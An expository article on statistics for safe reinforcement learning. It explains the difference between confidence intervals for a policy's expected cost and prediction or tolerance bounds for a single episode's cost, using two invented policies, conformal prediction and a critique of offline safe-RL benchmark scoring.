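# Prediction intervals for one episode's cost and confidence intervals for a policy's expected cost

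## What does each interval promise?

Confidence intervals and prediction intervals are ranges computed from data to express uncertainty. A confidence interval is for a fixed quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a system's average cost. A prediction interval is for a single future observation, such as the cost of the system's next run. The two are easy to confuse because both carry a percentage, often 95%, and both can have either two endpoints or one upper bound. But the percentage applies to different things, and this matters when someone has to show from recorded data, before a decision system goes into use, that its cost will stay under a limit.

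### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Examples include a scheme for adjusting a patient's medication and the program that picks the next clip on a video platform. An episode is one complete run of the policy, and the episode cost, C, is the total cost of that run. C is random because the policy may choose its actions partly by chance and because the same actions can have different outcomes.

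The expected cost, E[C], is the mean of C over all the episodes that the policy could produce. It is unknown, but it does not change from one run to the next. Most of the literature measures rewards rather than costs, but makes the same distinction between one run and the average. For example, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, calls the discounted sum of rewards along one trajectory its "return", and the expected return over trajectories the policy's "value".

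A cost quantile is also a fixed number. The 95th percentile of the cost is the smallest number x for which P(C ≤ x) is at least 0.95, so at most 5% of episodes cost more than x. Conversely, the exceedance probability is the share of episodes that cost more than a given limit d.

Running a new policy just to learn its cost is often impractical, as Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) point out in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, with healthcare among their examples. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of the new policy, called the target policy, from records produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that much of the practical use of off-policy evaluation lies in its confidence intervals, because a wide interval indicates that the data do not support a firm claim about the target policy.

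The importance ratio connects the two policies. It is the probability of the recorded actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose an episode has three decisions, and the target policy gives each recorded action probability 0.6 where the behaviour policy gave it 0.3. The ratio is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so such an episode is eight times as common under the target policy as in the records. The arithmetic below does not need this ratio because it assumes that the recorded episodes came from the target policy itself.

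### What is random and what is fixed

Write D for a dataset of n recorded episode costs. A 95% confidence interval for the expected cost is a procedure that turns D into two endpoints, L(D) and U(D), such that

P( L(D) ≤ E[C] ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 0.95.

Only the dataset is random in a confidence interval's coverage statement. E[C] is fixed, while the endpoints would vary if the data were collected repeatedly. In *Coverage Intervals*, a review of how measurement scientists use such intervals, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) say that the confidence describes the procedure's long-run performance and guarantees nothing about any particular interval. It also doesn't indicate how far a single episode's cost may be from the mean.

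For a prediction interval the thing to be captured is random as well. If C₁ to Cₙ are the recorded costs and Cₙ₊₁ is the cost of the next episode, the requirement is

P( L(D) ≤ Cₙ₊₁ ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability runs over the dataset and the next episode together. The name for this is marginal coverage at level 1 − α. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction for policies: standard off-policy evaluation looks for a confidence interval for the expected outcome, while they want a range that covers the outcome itself. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, who treat problems with a single decision per episode, give a reason for wanting it, which is that an expectation leaves out the variability of the outcome.

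A tolerance bound keeps the two sources of chance apart. It is an upper bound U(D) with two numbers attached, ε and δ, and it satisfies

P( at most a share ε of future episodes cost more than U(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Once D has been collected, the share of future episodes above U(D) is fixed but unknown. The outer probability is over datasets only. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 99 datasets in 100 yield a bound that no more than 5% of episodes exceed. Machine-learning papers often call this a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct". It is an upper confidence limit for a cost quantile, in this example the 95th percentile.

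Stoudt and colleagues compute all three intervals for sixteen measurements of the iron content of an ore powder, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies in 100-gram units as a reference material. The measurements average 67.10% iron with a standard deviation of 0.47. The 95% confidence interval for the mean over all units runs from 66.85 to 67.35. The 95% prediction interval for the single unit that a customer will receive runs from 66.07 to 68.14, about four times as wide. A tolerance interval that should contain 90% of the units, with 95% confidence, runs from 65.95 to 68.25. Fifteen of the sixteen measurements lie inside the prediction interval, but only seven lie inside the confidence interval, which is meant to contain the mean rather than individual units.

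### Two policies and a limit of 20

Two invented policies make the same contrast for costs. Let the cost limit be d = 20.

Under policy A, 97% of episodes have costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 20, and the other 3% are disasters that cost 500. The mean cost is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 500 = 24.7, of which 15 comes from the disasters. The mean squared cost is about 7,629; subtracting 24.7² gives a variance of about 7,019 and a standard deviation of about 84. Yet the 95th percentile is only 20 × 0.95/0.97, or about 19.6, because the disasters are all in the top 3% of costs.

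Under policy B, costs are uniform between 8 and 28. The mean is 18, the standard deviation about 5.8 and the 95th percentile 27.

A's mean is above the limit and its 95th percentile is just below it, while B's mean is below the limit and its 95th percentile is above it. The probability of exceeding the limit is 3% for A and 40% for B.

### How the widths change with more episodes

Suppose an analyst runs each policy for 1,000 episodes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and n is the number of episodes. This gives a margin of about ±5.2 for A (1.96 × 84/31.6) and about ±0.36 for B. Running four times as many episodes would halve both margins.

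Almost all of the uncertainty about A's mean comes from how many disasters the dataset happens to contain. A thousand episodes include 30 on average, but any number from about 20 to 40 would be unsurprising, and each disaster moves the sample mean by roughly half a unit. The formula also relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. For a policy like A, this approximation can be very poor in small samples. A set of 100 episodes has nearly a 5% chance of containing no disasters. The analyst would then see a mean near 10 and a standard deviation near 6, and report something like 10 ± 1.1 for a policy whose true mean is 24.7.

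As n grows, a prediction interval narrows toward a width set by the spread of individual episode costs, whereas a confidence interval narrows toward zero. When the data follow a bell curve, the textbook prediction interval replaces the confidence interval's s/√n with s√(1 + 1/n). The 1/n term accounts for error in estimating the mean and shrinks as n grows. The 1 accounts for the next episode's scatter around the mean, which would remain even if the analyst knew the mean exactly.

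That textbook formula works poorly for A and B because neither distribution looks like a bell curve. With 1,000 episodes, it gives a range for A of roughly −140 to 189, which includes impossible negative costs and excludes every disaster. For B it gives about 6.7 to 29.3, which is wider than the full range of possible costs. Taking percentiles directly from the distribution works better, but the choice of percentiles matters for A. A two-sided 95% interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end runs from about 0.5 to 500, because disasters make up 3% of episodes and so can't all fall in the top 2.5%. A one-sided 95% bound stops at 19.6. A cost limit concerns only the upper end, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice here.

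The table compares the widths of the two kinds of interval. The half-widths for the mean use the true standard deviations, and the prediction bounds come from the ranking method explained next.

| Episodes | Mean of A, 95% confidence | Mean of B, 95% confidence | Next cost under A, 95% upper bound | Next cost under B, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±16.4 | ±1.1 | about 19.5, but 500 in 18% of datasets | about 27 |
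| 1,000 | ±5.2 | ±0.36 | about 19.6 | about 27 |
| 10,000 | ±1.6 | ±0.11 | about 19.6 | about 27 |

With 10,000 episodes instead of 100, the prediction bounds vary less from one dataset to the next. They do not move down towards the mean, and the bound for A settles below the mean.

### The conformal upper bound and its proof

Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction intervals from ranks, without assuming any shape for the distribution. In its simplest form, for a single upper bound on the next cost, it has two steps. Sort the n recorded costs, which in this role go by the name of calibration data, from smallest to largest. Then take as the bound the cost at rank

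k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so the bound is the 951st smallest cost.

The guarantee assumes only that the costs C₁ to Cₙ₊₁, including the future one, are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is weaker than independence; random draws without replacement from a finite pool also satisfy it. Costs that drift upwards over the months violate it. Records from a different policy generally do too, so they must be weighted.

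To prove this, assume for now that no two costs are equal, and let R be the rank of the next cost Cₙ₊₁ among all n + 1 costs.

By exchangeability, the future cost is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the n + 1 costs, so R takes each of the values 1, 2, …, n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).

The bound holds exactly when R ≤ k. If Cₙ₊₁ is below the k-th smallest recorded cost, at most k − 1 recorded costs are smaller than it, so its rank R is at most k. If it is above, at least k recorded costs are smaller, so R is at least k + 1.

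So the probability that the next cost stays within the bound is P(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 episodes, the coverage is 951/1,001, or 95.005%.

The formula uses n + 1 because the future cost is ranked along with the n recorded ones. With 100 recorded costs sorted from lowest to highest, the correct rank for a 95% bound is 96, which gives coverage of about 95.05%. Taking the 95th cost instead gives coverage of 95/101, about 94.1%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) reaches the same bound by adding an infinite cost to the recorded ones, as a stand-in for the unseen cost, and taking the ordinary 95% quantile of the enlarged list. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19 episodes, and a finite 99% bound at least 99. With fewer episodes, the required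 rank is larger than n and the bound is infinite, but if episode cost has a known maximum, that maximum can serve as the bound instead.

Costs can tie, since every disaster under A costs exactly 500. Breaking ties at random when ranking, as in the proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), makes R uniform again. Whenever R ≤ k, the next cost is still no larger than the bound. The bound may also hold when R > k, if the next cost equals it. Ties can therefore only raise the coverage, by at most the number of tied costs divided by n + 1.

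Stoudt and colleagues also report a prediction interval for the iron data that runs from the smallest of the sixteen measurements to the largest. Its confidence is 0.8824, although they had asked for 95%, and the same counting explains why. A seventeenth measurement is equally likely to take any of seventeen ranks, and it falls outside the interval only if it ranks lowest or highest, so the confidence is 15/17.

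Ranking raw costs is the simplest choice, but most applications rank prediction errors. Someone might train a model to predict an episode's cost from its starting situation, compute the model's errors on separate calibration episodes, and put a margin around each new prediction equal to the error at rank k. The same proof applies with errors in place of costs. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the coverage holds however bad the model is, although a bad model makes the margin wide.

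### An average over calibration sets

The 95% in this guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration data and the new case. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) describes the coverage as marginal across all samples of n calibration cases plus one new case. An analyst has only one calibration set, and the bound computed from it may cover more or less than 95% of new cases.

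With 19 episodes, the bound is the largest of the 19 costs, and the gap can be large. Under B, the 90th percentile is 26, and all 19 costs fall below it with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. So about one analyst in seven gets a nominal 95% bound that more than 10% of future episodes exceed. Others get a bound close to 28, which almost no episode exceeds. Averaged over all analysts, the chance that a future episode's cost falls within the bound is 95%.

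Under A, coverage depends mostly on whether the 19 episodes include a disaster. In 56% of datasets they don't, so the bound is below 20 and the next episode exceeds it about 8% of the time on average. In the other 44%, the bound is 500, which no episode can exceed. Coverage therefore averages about 92% in the first group and is 100% in the second. The overall average is 95.6%, slightly above the nominal level because of the ties at 500.

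The coverage guarantee also averages over different kinds of episode. If hard starting conditions are rare, a bound can fail on most of the hard episodes and still hold for 95% of all episodes, because it holds on enough of the easy ones. Taufiq and colleagues state both limits for their own intervals, whose coverage is conditional on neither a given starting situation nor a fixed calibration set.

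If the episodes are independent, coverage varies less between calibration sets as the sets get larger. For costs without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of coverage across sets of n episodes as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so most calibration sets yield a true coverage between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Close to half of the sets still fall short of 95%. An analyst who wants a stated confidence that her own set reaches 95% has to use a somewhat higher-ranked cost, which makes the result a tolerance bound.

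## Which question does a cost limit ask?

Whether a policy meets a cost limit of 20 depends on which quantity has to stay under 20. Policy B meets the limit only on average, and policy A meets it only in the sense that 95% of its episodes stay under 20. Published work uses five main forms of cost constraint, and a bound that shows a policy satisfies one form may be useless for another.

### Five forms of constraint

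The most common form limits the expected cost:

E[C] ≤ d.

The limit on expected cost comes from the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in the 1990s. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions available in each state and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d.

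A chance constraint limits the exceedance probability:

P(C > d) ≤ ε.

A quantile constraint requires q ≤ d, where d is the cost limit and q is the cost quantile at level 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, q is the 95th percentile, so at most one episode in twenty may cost more than d.

The chance and quantile forms are the same constraint. If q is at most d, then at most a share ε of episodes cost more than d, because at least a share 1 − ε cost no more than q. Conversely, if at most a share ε of episodes cost more than d, then P(C ≤ d) is at least 1 − ε. Since q is defined as the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) is at least 1 − ε, q is at most d. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this equivalence to turn a limit on the probability of exceeding d into a limit on a quantile, which its algorithm enforces.

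Finance calls a quantile of cost or loss "value at risk", and the "confidence level" that accompanies it is easy to confuse with that of a confidence interval. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value at risk for a given "confidence level", meaning a share of episodes such as 95%, which does not depend on how much data has been collected. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses the phrase for the permitted probability of a high cost, so a smaller "confidence level" makes its chance constraint stricter.

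A chance constraint is also a mean constraint on a different cost. Let I be 1 if the episode costs more than d and 0 otherwise. The mean of I is the probability that I equals 1, so

E[I] = P(C > d),

and the constraint becomes E[I] ≤ ε. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it in this way and notes that, in principle, standard methods for expected-cost constraints can then solve it. The practical difficulty is that I depends on the total for the whole episode and isn't a sum of separate step costs. The best next action therefore depends on how much cost the episode has already run up, and the running total has to be part of the state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) avoids this in one setting by looking at the cost of a single step once the system has settled into steady running. There each step has its own yes-or-no reward, and ordinary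 methods for maximising an average reward apply.

Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share ε of episodes. Its usual formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε },

where the quantile q is a value of η that attains the minimum. In words, it is the quantile plus the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed it. The mean of the worst 5% can't be lower than the 95th percentile, nor lower than the mean of all episodes. So a policy with CVaR ≤ d also satisfies the mean, chance and quantile constraints at the same d and ε. The reverse doesn't hold, as policy A will show.

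The strictest form allows no episode above d at all: P(C ≤ d) = 1.

### A and B under each form

The table applies the five forms to both policies with d = 20 and ε = 0.05.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 20 | 24.7, fails | 18, passes | Upper confidence limit for the mean |
| At most 5% of episodes above 20 | 3%, passes | 40%, fails | Upper confidence limit for a proportion |
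| 95th percentile at most 20 | 19.6, passes | 27, fails | Tolerance bound |
| CVaR of the worst 5% at most 20 | about 308, fails | 27.5, fails | Upper confidence limit for CVaR |
| No episode above 20 | 500, fails | 28, fails | A known cost cap of 20 or less |

A's CVaR is so high because the worst 5% of its episodes consist of the 3% that cost 500 and another 2% that cost just under 20.

The mean and chance constraints give different results for A because only the mean depends on the size of a disaster. A's exceedance probability is 3% whether its disasters cost 21, 500 or five million, but its mean would fall to about 10.3 if they cost 21 instead of 500. The result of the chance constraint also depends on ε. At ε = 0.02, A fails, and its 98th percentile is 500.

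Each of the first four rows concerns a fixed property of the policy, so the bound that certifies it is a confidence limit. The tolerance bound is also a confidence limit. None of these rows requires a prediction bound, which would suit a promise about the next patient's treatment.

Suppose again that the analyst has 1,000 episodes recorded under the policy itself. In a typical dataset, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the mean is about 18.3 for B, which is low enough to certify that B meets the cost limit of 20. The upper confidence limit for A is about 29, so A cannot be certified. This doesn't prove that A breaks the cost limit, because its two-sided interval runs from about 19.5 to 29.9, so the data are just compatible with a mean below 20.

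The analyst can check the chance constraint by counting the episodes that cost more than 20. If the true probability of exceeding 20 were 5%, a thousand episodes would contain 50 such episodes on average, and 38 or fewer in less than 5% of datasets. The analyst can therefore certify the constraint with 95% confidence if the count is 38 or fewer. This happens in about 94% of datasets for A and practically never for B, which has around 400 episodes above 20.

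No number of episodes within the limit can prove that the exceedance probability is zero, as the last row requires. If none of 1,000 episodes has a cost above 20, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the exceedance probability is below about 0.3%. Proving that it is zero requires other knowledge, for example that a mechanism ends the episode before the total reaches the limit.

When the records come from another policy, all of these calculations need the importance ratio. Even when the records come from the same policy, CVaR can be hard to estimate because it depends on costs that may be too rare to appear in the data.

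### What offline constrained reinforcement learning tests

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. Offline reinforcement learning trains it from recorded data alone, and offline constrained (or "safe") reinforcement learning adds a cost limit. Of the five forms, recent papers in this area mostly use the expected cost. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) maximises expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below a limit κ. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which allow no violation at any step, from soft constraints, which keep the expected total cost below a threshold, and adopts the soft kind.

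Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, come closer to addressing the cost of a single episode. Their algorithm collects new data as it trains, so it isn't offline, but it learns from data that earlier versions of the policy produced. They define the cumulative cost as a random variable and train their model to estimate its quantiles, but they constrain its expectation.

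Most of the offline papers report results on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving. To score an algorithm, researchers train a policy on these trajectories, run it in the simulator and divide its average episode cost by the limit. The policy counts as safe if this normalised cost is below 1.

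Each score in the original benchmark results averages 180 evaluation episodes, 20 from each of nine trained policies (three random seeds at each of three cost limits). According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the limits are 10, 20 and 40 in two simulators and 20, 40 and 80 in the third. Averaging over limits can hide a failure at the strictest one. For example, normalised costs of 1.6, 0.7 and 0.6 average to 0.97, which counts as safe even though the algorithm exceeded the strictest limit by 60%.

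Later papers often use a single low limit. Chemingui and colleagues set it at 5 and average three training runs of 20 episodes each. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also use 60 episodes, with limits of 10 or 5 depending on the simulator. Their method is designed to find states from which a policy can avoid every future violation, a much stricter aim than a low average. But they follow the DSRL protocol to compare their results with earlier ones, and they state that the scores measure average episode cost rather than safety in every state. They also write the standard expected-cost constraint with discounting, which gives later costs less weight, but score undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, one unit of cost at step 100 counts as 0.37 in the constraint and as 1 in the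 score.

This scoring rule compares a sample mean with the limit. It doesn't use a confidence interval, so it doesn't account for the possibility that 60 episodes had unusually low costs by chance. A sample of 60 episodes from policy A would pass the test at a limit of 20 about 46% of the time. No disaster would occur in 16% of samples, and exactly one would occur in another 30%, which leaves the average near 18.

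The average is taken over policies as well as episodes, but anyone who deploys a policy deploys only one of them. On CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so three costs can have that mean and standard deviation only if two are close to 0 and the third is about 1.9. One of the three trained policies therefore had an average cost nearly twice the limit, even though the result counts as safe. Chemingui and colleagues' figures for DroneRun, 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, likewise imply one policy at about twice the limit.

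The rule is a reasonable way to compare algorithms. It requires few resources, and in a simulator nobody gets hurt if a policy fails. It can't certify a policy before deployment, because the evaluation episodes are runs of the new policy, which someone working from recorded data doesn't have. Chemingui and colleagues designed their practical algorithm to avoid off-policy evaluation during training because they consider it unstable and computationally demanding. Their method produces a policy but doesn't estimate from the records what that policy will cost.

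### A budget for every trajectory

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) impose the strictest of the five forms. Every trajectory must cost at most b, a budget that can change between episodes. In one of their examples, an advertising system, each advertiser sets its own budget, and retraining the policy for every new budget would be impractical. They describe the usual expected-cost constraint as "rough" and argue that a single violation could be catastrophic in safety-critical domains.

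Their method changes the probabilities of whole trajectories in the recorded data. It sets the probability of every over-budget trajectory to zero and gives more weight to the remaining ones the higher their reward. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the new distribution close to the recorded one. Removing the over-budget trajectories produces a divergence of −ln P, where P is the share of recorded trajectories within budget, so a solution exists only if the limit is at least that large. With a budget of 20, the minimum limit is about 0.03 for records from policy A, where 97% of episodes are within budget, and about 0.51 for records from policy B, where 60% are.

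By this measure A is already almost compliant, but the calculation also shows a weakness in the approach, because a policy controls only actions. A new policy can avoid A's disasters if they follow from particular actions, but if they come from chance events in the environment, deleting them from a distribution on paper won't stop them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their reformulation is exact only when the environment is deterministic, and they prove a bound on the error in the estimated reward and cost. Their guarantee that trajectories stay within budget "with probability one" is a theoretical property of the planned trajectories, not a bound on what an observer would measure after deployment.

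### When a limit on the mean makes sense

A limit on mean cost suits an operator who bears the total cost of many episodes. If a company runs 10,000 episodes and can spend 200,000 units on them, it needs an average of 20 or less, however the cost is spread across episodes. The same applies to a vehicle fleet's energy use or the repair bill for a warehouse's robots. B is the right choice for such an operator, even though 40% of B's episodes cost more than 20.

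Limits on mean cost are also much easier to optimise under. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected step costs, so methods that estimate future reward can estimate future cost too. Chemingui and colleagues allow a random choice among policies, which makes expected reward and expected cost linear in the probabilities of choosing each one. If at least one policy is strictly under the limit, the constrained problem then has the same solution as an unconstrained problem that subtracts a suitable constant multiple of each step's cost from its reward. Any offline algorithm can work on the unconstrained problem.

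A limit on mean cost can be satisfied even when some episodes run under a policy that fails it. If an operator randomly picks A for 29% of episodes and B for the rest, the expected cost is about 19.9, which satisfies the limit even though A alone does not.

Per-episode limits are meant to protect the person who bears the cost. A patient has one course of treatment, and a low average over other patients doesn't help her if hers goes badly. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection to limits on expected cost, because many real environments require control over whether the cost exceeds the threshold, and a limit on the average doesn't provide it. An average also lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, which makes sense for money but not for deaths, so the objection is stronger when the harm is irreversible.

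A chance constraint is not always the safer choice. Policy A satisfies the chance constraint at ε = 0.05 but violates the mean limit, because it costs 500 in 3% of its episodes. To guard against rare, severe harm, a constraint has to depend on the far end of the distribution, through a very small ε, a limit on CVaR or a cap that the system physically can't exceed. A chance constraint at 5% suits harms that are all about equally bad once they pass the threshold, such as missing a deadline.

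### From one episode to many

These two kinds of limit are the ends of a scale, and the number of episodes that the policy will run marks the position on it. Suppose that the analyst wants a range for the average cost of the next m episodes, based on n recorded ones. The average of the recorded costs has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single episode's cost. The average of the future costs has variance σ²/m. If all the episodes are independent, the difference between the two averages has variance σ²/n + σ²/m, so the interval has a half-width of about

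z · σ · √(1/n + 1/m),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. When m = 1, this is the textbook prediction interval for one episode. As m grows, the 1/m term disappears and the formula becomes the confidence interval for the mean.

The table gives the half-width for B with n = 1,000 and the probability, under each policy, that the average cost of the next m episodes exceeds 20.

| Future episodes, m | Half-width for B's average | Average above 20 under A | Average above 20 under B |
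|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±11.3 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | ±3.6 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | ±1.2 | 66% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | ±0.51 | 97% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | ±0.38 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

A is much less likely than B to break the limit in a single episode. By ten episodes, A is more likely to break it, because the chance of at least one disaster has risen to 26% and a single disaster pushes the average above 20. An operator who knows how many episodes lie ahead can look up the risk for that number without choosing between a mean limit and a per-episode limit.

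A limit on expected cost is not quite enough to protect a budget. If a policy's expected cost were exactly 20, the average cost across a large fleet would exceed 20 about half the time. An operator with a fixed budget needs an upper prediction bound for the average cost of her m episodes, which is always somewhat above the confidence limit for the mean. The formula also fails when something like a faulty software update or bad weather affects every vehicle at once, because adding vehicles doesn't average out a shared effect.

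The formula also assumes a bell curve, which is risky for a policy like A. In *Batch Predictive Inference*, Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024) construct intervals for the average of m future outcomes, assuming only exchangeability. They note that researchers often care about a particular finite group rather than a hypothetical infinite population. For example, a school administrator may want to know how a new teaching method will affect the students enrolled in a programme.

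A simple conformal approach to bounding the average cost of m future episodes divides the recorded episodes into groups of m, averages each group and ranks the averages. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 averages, but 1,000 episodes with m = 100 give only ten. Lee and colleagues instead consider every way the m future costs could be interleaved with the n recorded ones. Exchangeability makes all these arrangements equally likely. Each arrangement places every future cost between two neighbouring recorded costs, which limits how high or low the future average can be. A set of arrangements with a total probability of at least 95% then yields an interval for the average. Lee and colleagues show that this computation is intractable in general, but they give an efficient algorithm for the mean and for quantiles. The intervals can remain informative even when m equals or exceeds n. They also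 extend the method to cases where the future episodes' starting situations have a different distribution from the recorded ones.

With 1,000 recorded episodes and 100 future ones, a 95% upper bound from ranks on the average future cost is infinite unless costs have a known cap. The largest of all n + m costs is equally likely to be any of them, so it is a future one with probability m/(n + m), which is 9% here. Any set of arrangements with 95% probability must therefore include some in which the largest cost is a future one, and the data put no ceiling on that cost. If the analyst of policy B knows only that no episode can cost more than 500, the bound has to allow for one of the 100 future episodes costing 500, which raises it to about 23, above the limit of 20. A bound on the median of the 100 future costs avoids this problem because one extreme cost barely moves the median.

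The same method works for any function of the future costs that never decreases when one of them increases, such as the share of costs above a threshold. This gives a finite version of the chance constraint, in which at most 5 of the next 100 episodes may cost more than 20. In the long run, only 3% of Policy A's episodes cost more than 20, but it would still violate this constraint in about 8% of 100-episode batches.

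## Can one interval stand in for the other?

An analyst who has computed one of the two intervals may use it in place of the other, as some published off-policy work does. Suppose again that the records come from the policy under test, so that this substitution is the only source of error.

### A confidence interval as a range for the next cost

With 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for B's mean is about 0.72 wide. B's costs are uniform over a range of 20, so the interval contains about 3.6% of future costs. The share falls as the interval narrows, from about 11% with 100 episodes to 1.1% with 10,000.

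A never produces a cost between 20 and 500, so its confidence interval from 1,000 episodes, 19.5 to 29.9, contains only the 2.4% of episodes that cost between 19.5 and 20. With 10,000 episodes, the interval narrows to about 23.1 to 26.3, which includes none of A's possible costs.

The error is harder to notice with one-sided limits. B's 95% upper confidence limit for the mean is about 18.3, and nearly half of B's episodes cost more than that. A's limit is about 29, which only 3% of episodes exceed, so it would also serve as a 95% prediction bound, but only because of the shape of A's cost distribution. At any confidence level, the limit approaches the mean as data accumulate, so the share of episodes below the limit approaches the share that cost less than the mean. That share is 97% for A, 50% for B, and 1% for a policy that costs 20 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest.

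### A prediction bound as a limit on the mean

An analyst who compares the 95% upper prediction bound with a limit of 20 on expected cost would wrongly approve policy A, whose bound is 19.6 but whose mean cost is 24.7. The analyst would also wrongly reject policy B, whose bound is 27 but whose mean cost is 18.

Collecting more episodes doesn't help. A's bound is above its mean only when the cost at the required rank is a disaster, which happens in 44% of datasets with 19 episodes, 18% with 100 and fewer than 0.1% with 1,000. The analyst would report the bound as a 95% upper limit on the mean, but these percentages are its actual confidence.

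A higher level doesn't solve the problem either. At 99%, A's bound with 1,000 episodes is almost always 500, about twenty times its mean of 24.7. No level gives a bound near the mean, because A has no costs near it. A 99% bound can also fall below the mean when a policy's disasters are rarer and larger. If 0.5% of episodes cost 3,000 and the rest have costs uniform between 0 and 20, the 99th percentile is 19.9 and the mean is about 25.

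### How far a quantile can lie below the mean

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the gap. Let μ be the mean cost and σ the standard deviation. For any λ > 0,

P(C ≤ μ − λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

For any u ≥ 0, every episode that costs μ − λ or less has (μ − C + u)² ≥ (λ + u)². The mean of (μ − C + u)² over all episodes is σ² + u², and squares can't be negative, so the share of such episodes is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². Setting u = σ²/λ minimizes this fraction and proves the inequality.

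Now suppose that the p-quantile q lies below the mean, at q = μ − λ. By the definition of a quantile, P(C ≤ q) is at least p. Combining the two inequalities gives p ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²), which rearranges to

λ ≤ σ √((1 − p)/p).

At p = 0.95 the square root is 0.23, so the 95th percentile can be at most 0.23 standard deviations below the mean. It reaches this limit if 95% of episodes cost 10 and 5% cost 500. The 95th percentile is then 10, the mean is 34.5 and the standard deviation is about 107, so the gap of 24.5 is 0.23 standard deviations. For A, which has a standard deviation of 84, the limit is 19.2 and the actual gap is 5.1.

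Rare disasters make σ large, so a gap of 0.23σ can be large too. Adding 0.23σ to the prediction bound gives a limit on the mean only if the analyst knows σ, and σ is hard to estimate for the same reason the mean is. A sample of 100 episodes from A without a disaster gives a standard deviation near 6, so the estimated correction would be little more than 1, while the correction needed for A is about 5.

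The 95th percentile can lie much farther above the mean than below it, up to 4.36σ by the same argument applied to the upper tail. B's is about 1.6σ above, close to the 1.64σ of a bell curve. Most familiar distributions are similar, which is probably why the substitution looks harmless.

### When the substitution is safe but wasteful

If costs are symmetric around their mean, the mean is also the median, so any quantile above the 50th percentile is at or above the mean. Symmetry is a strong assumption for costs, because a nonnegative cost that is symmetric around its mean can never exceed twice the mean, which rules out disasters like A's.

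Moderate skew is safe too. For an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, the 95th percentile is about three times the mean. Even a lognormal cost, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has a mean above its 95th percentile only if the logarithm's standard deviation exceeds about 3.3, which means one standard deviation multiplies the cost by about 27. The danger comes from rare events that contribute a large part of the mean, and an analyst can't rule it out in advance. Zhang and colleagues found a very heavy-tailed outcome distribution in their data from a short-video platform.

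Even in the safe cases, you cannot infer the actual confidence from the stated level. The table gives the probability, over datasets of 1,000 episodes, that an upper prediction bound is at or above the policy's mean cost.

| Stated level of the prediction bound | Actual confidence for A's mean | Actual confidence for B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 | 51% |
| 60% | practically 0 | practically 100% |
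| 95% | under 0.1% | practically 100% |
| 97% | about 53% | practically 100% |
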